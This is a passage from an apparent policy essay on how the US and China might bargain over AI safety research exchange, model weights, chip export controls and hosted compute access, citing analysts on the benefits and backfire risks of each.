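Loke and Casper accept that each government may be tempted to use safety standards against the other, for instance by writing one that only the other side's models fail. Some safety research is also sensitive. A test of whether a model can attack a power grid explains fairly well how to attack one, so the two sides would have to exchange results and general methods and keep the most dangerous test material to themselves. Exchanging safety research also does not address the complaint that a rival takes weights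 and gives none back.

A state may have reason to publish much of its safety research without conditions. It benefits when its rival's systems don't fail, and that benefit may exceed the advantage it gives up by publishing a safety method, in which case it should publish even if it gets nothing in return. The two governments need a formal exchange mainly for information they would otherwise keep secret, such as reports of their own accidents.

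### Controlling chips or hosted access instead

Chips and hosted access suit a conditional bargain better than weights do. A government can sell chips to one country and refuse another, and a developer can end a customer's access the same day. In the terms of the model, a state that bargains with chips or access still has something to withhold in the next round, and can withhold it from a rival without necessarily hurting everyone else. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

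The United States already uses chips this way, though not to get Chinese firms to open up. Its controls have a large gap because restricted Chinese companies can rent powerful chips in foreign data centres over the internet, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls a path of least resistance. CNAS reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such remote access on November 16. The institute notes that the decision to let NVIDIA sell its H200 chips to China gives Chinese developers more high-end computing power than they would otherwise have. Washington could have asked for something in return for the sales, such as testing by both countries before a dangerous model's release.

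Critics think supply controls backfire. One argues in Lawfare that tighter controls leave Chinese firms more dependent on state resources, and so more inclined to follow the government's priorities. When American officials spoke of sanctions over distillation, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) accused them of penalising Chinese companies on fabricated grounds. The June order also showed that a control on hosted access can cut off a developer's fellow citizens.

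Chip controls may also affect how open China is. Researchers dispute how much the chip shortage explains China's open releases, but Cheung and Wang think it is a main reason Beijing supports openness. They cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told investors in May that China has 5 percent of America's computing power. If Cheung and Wang are right, a deal that gave China plenty of chips in return for continued openness would weaken one of its reasons to stay open.
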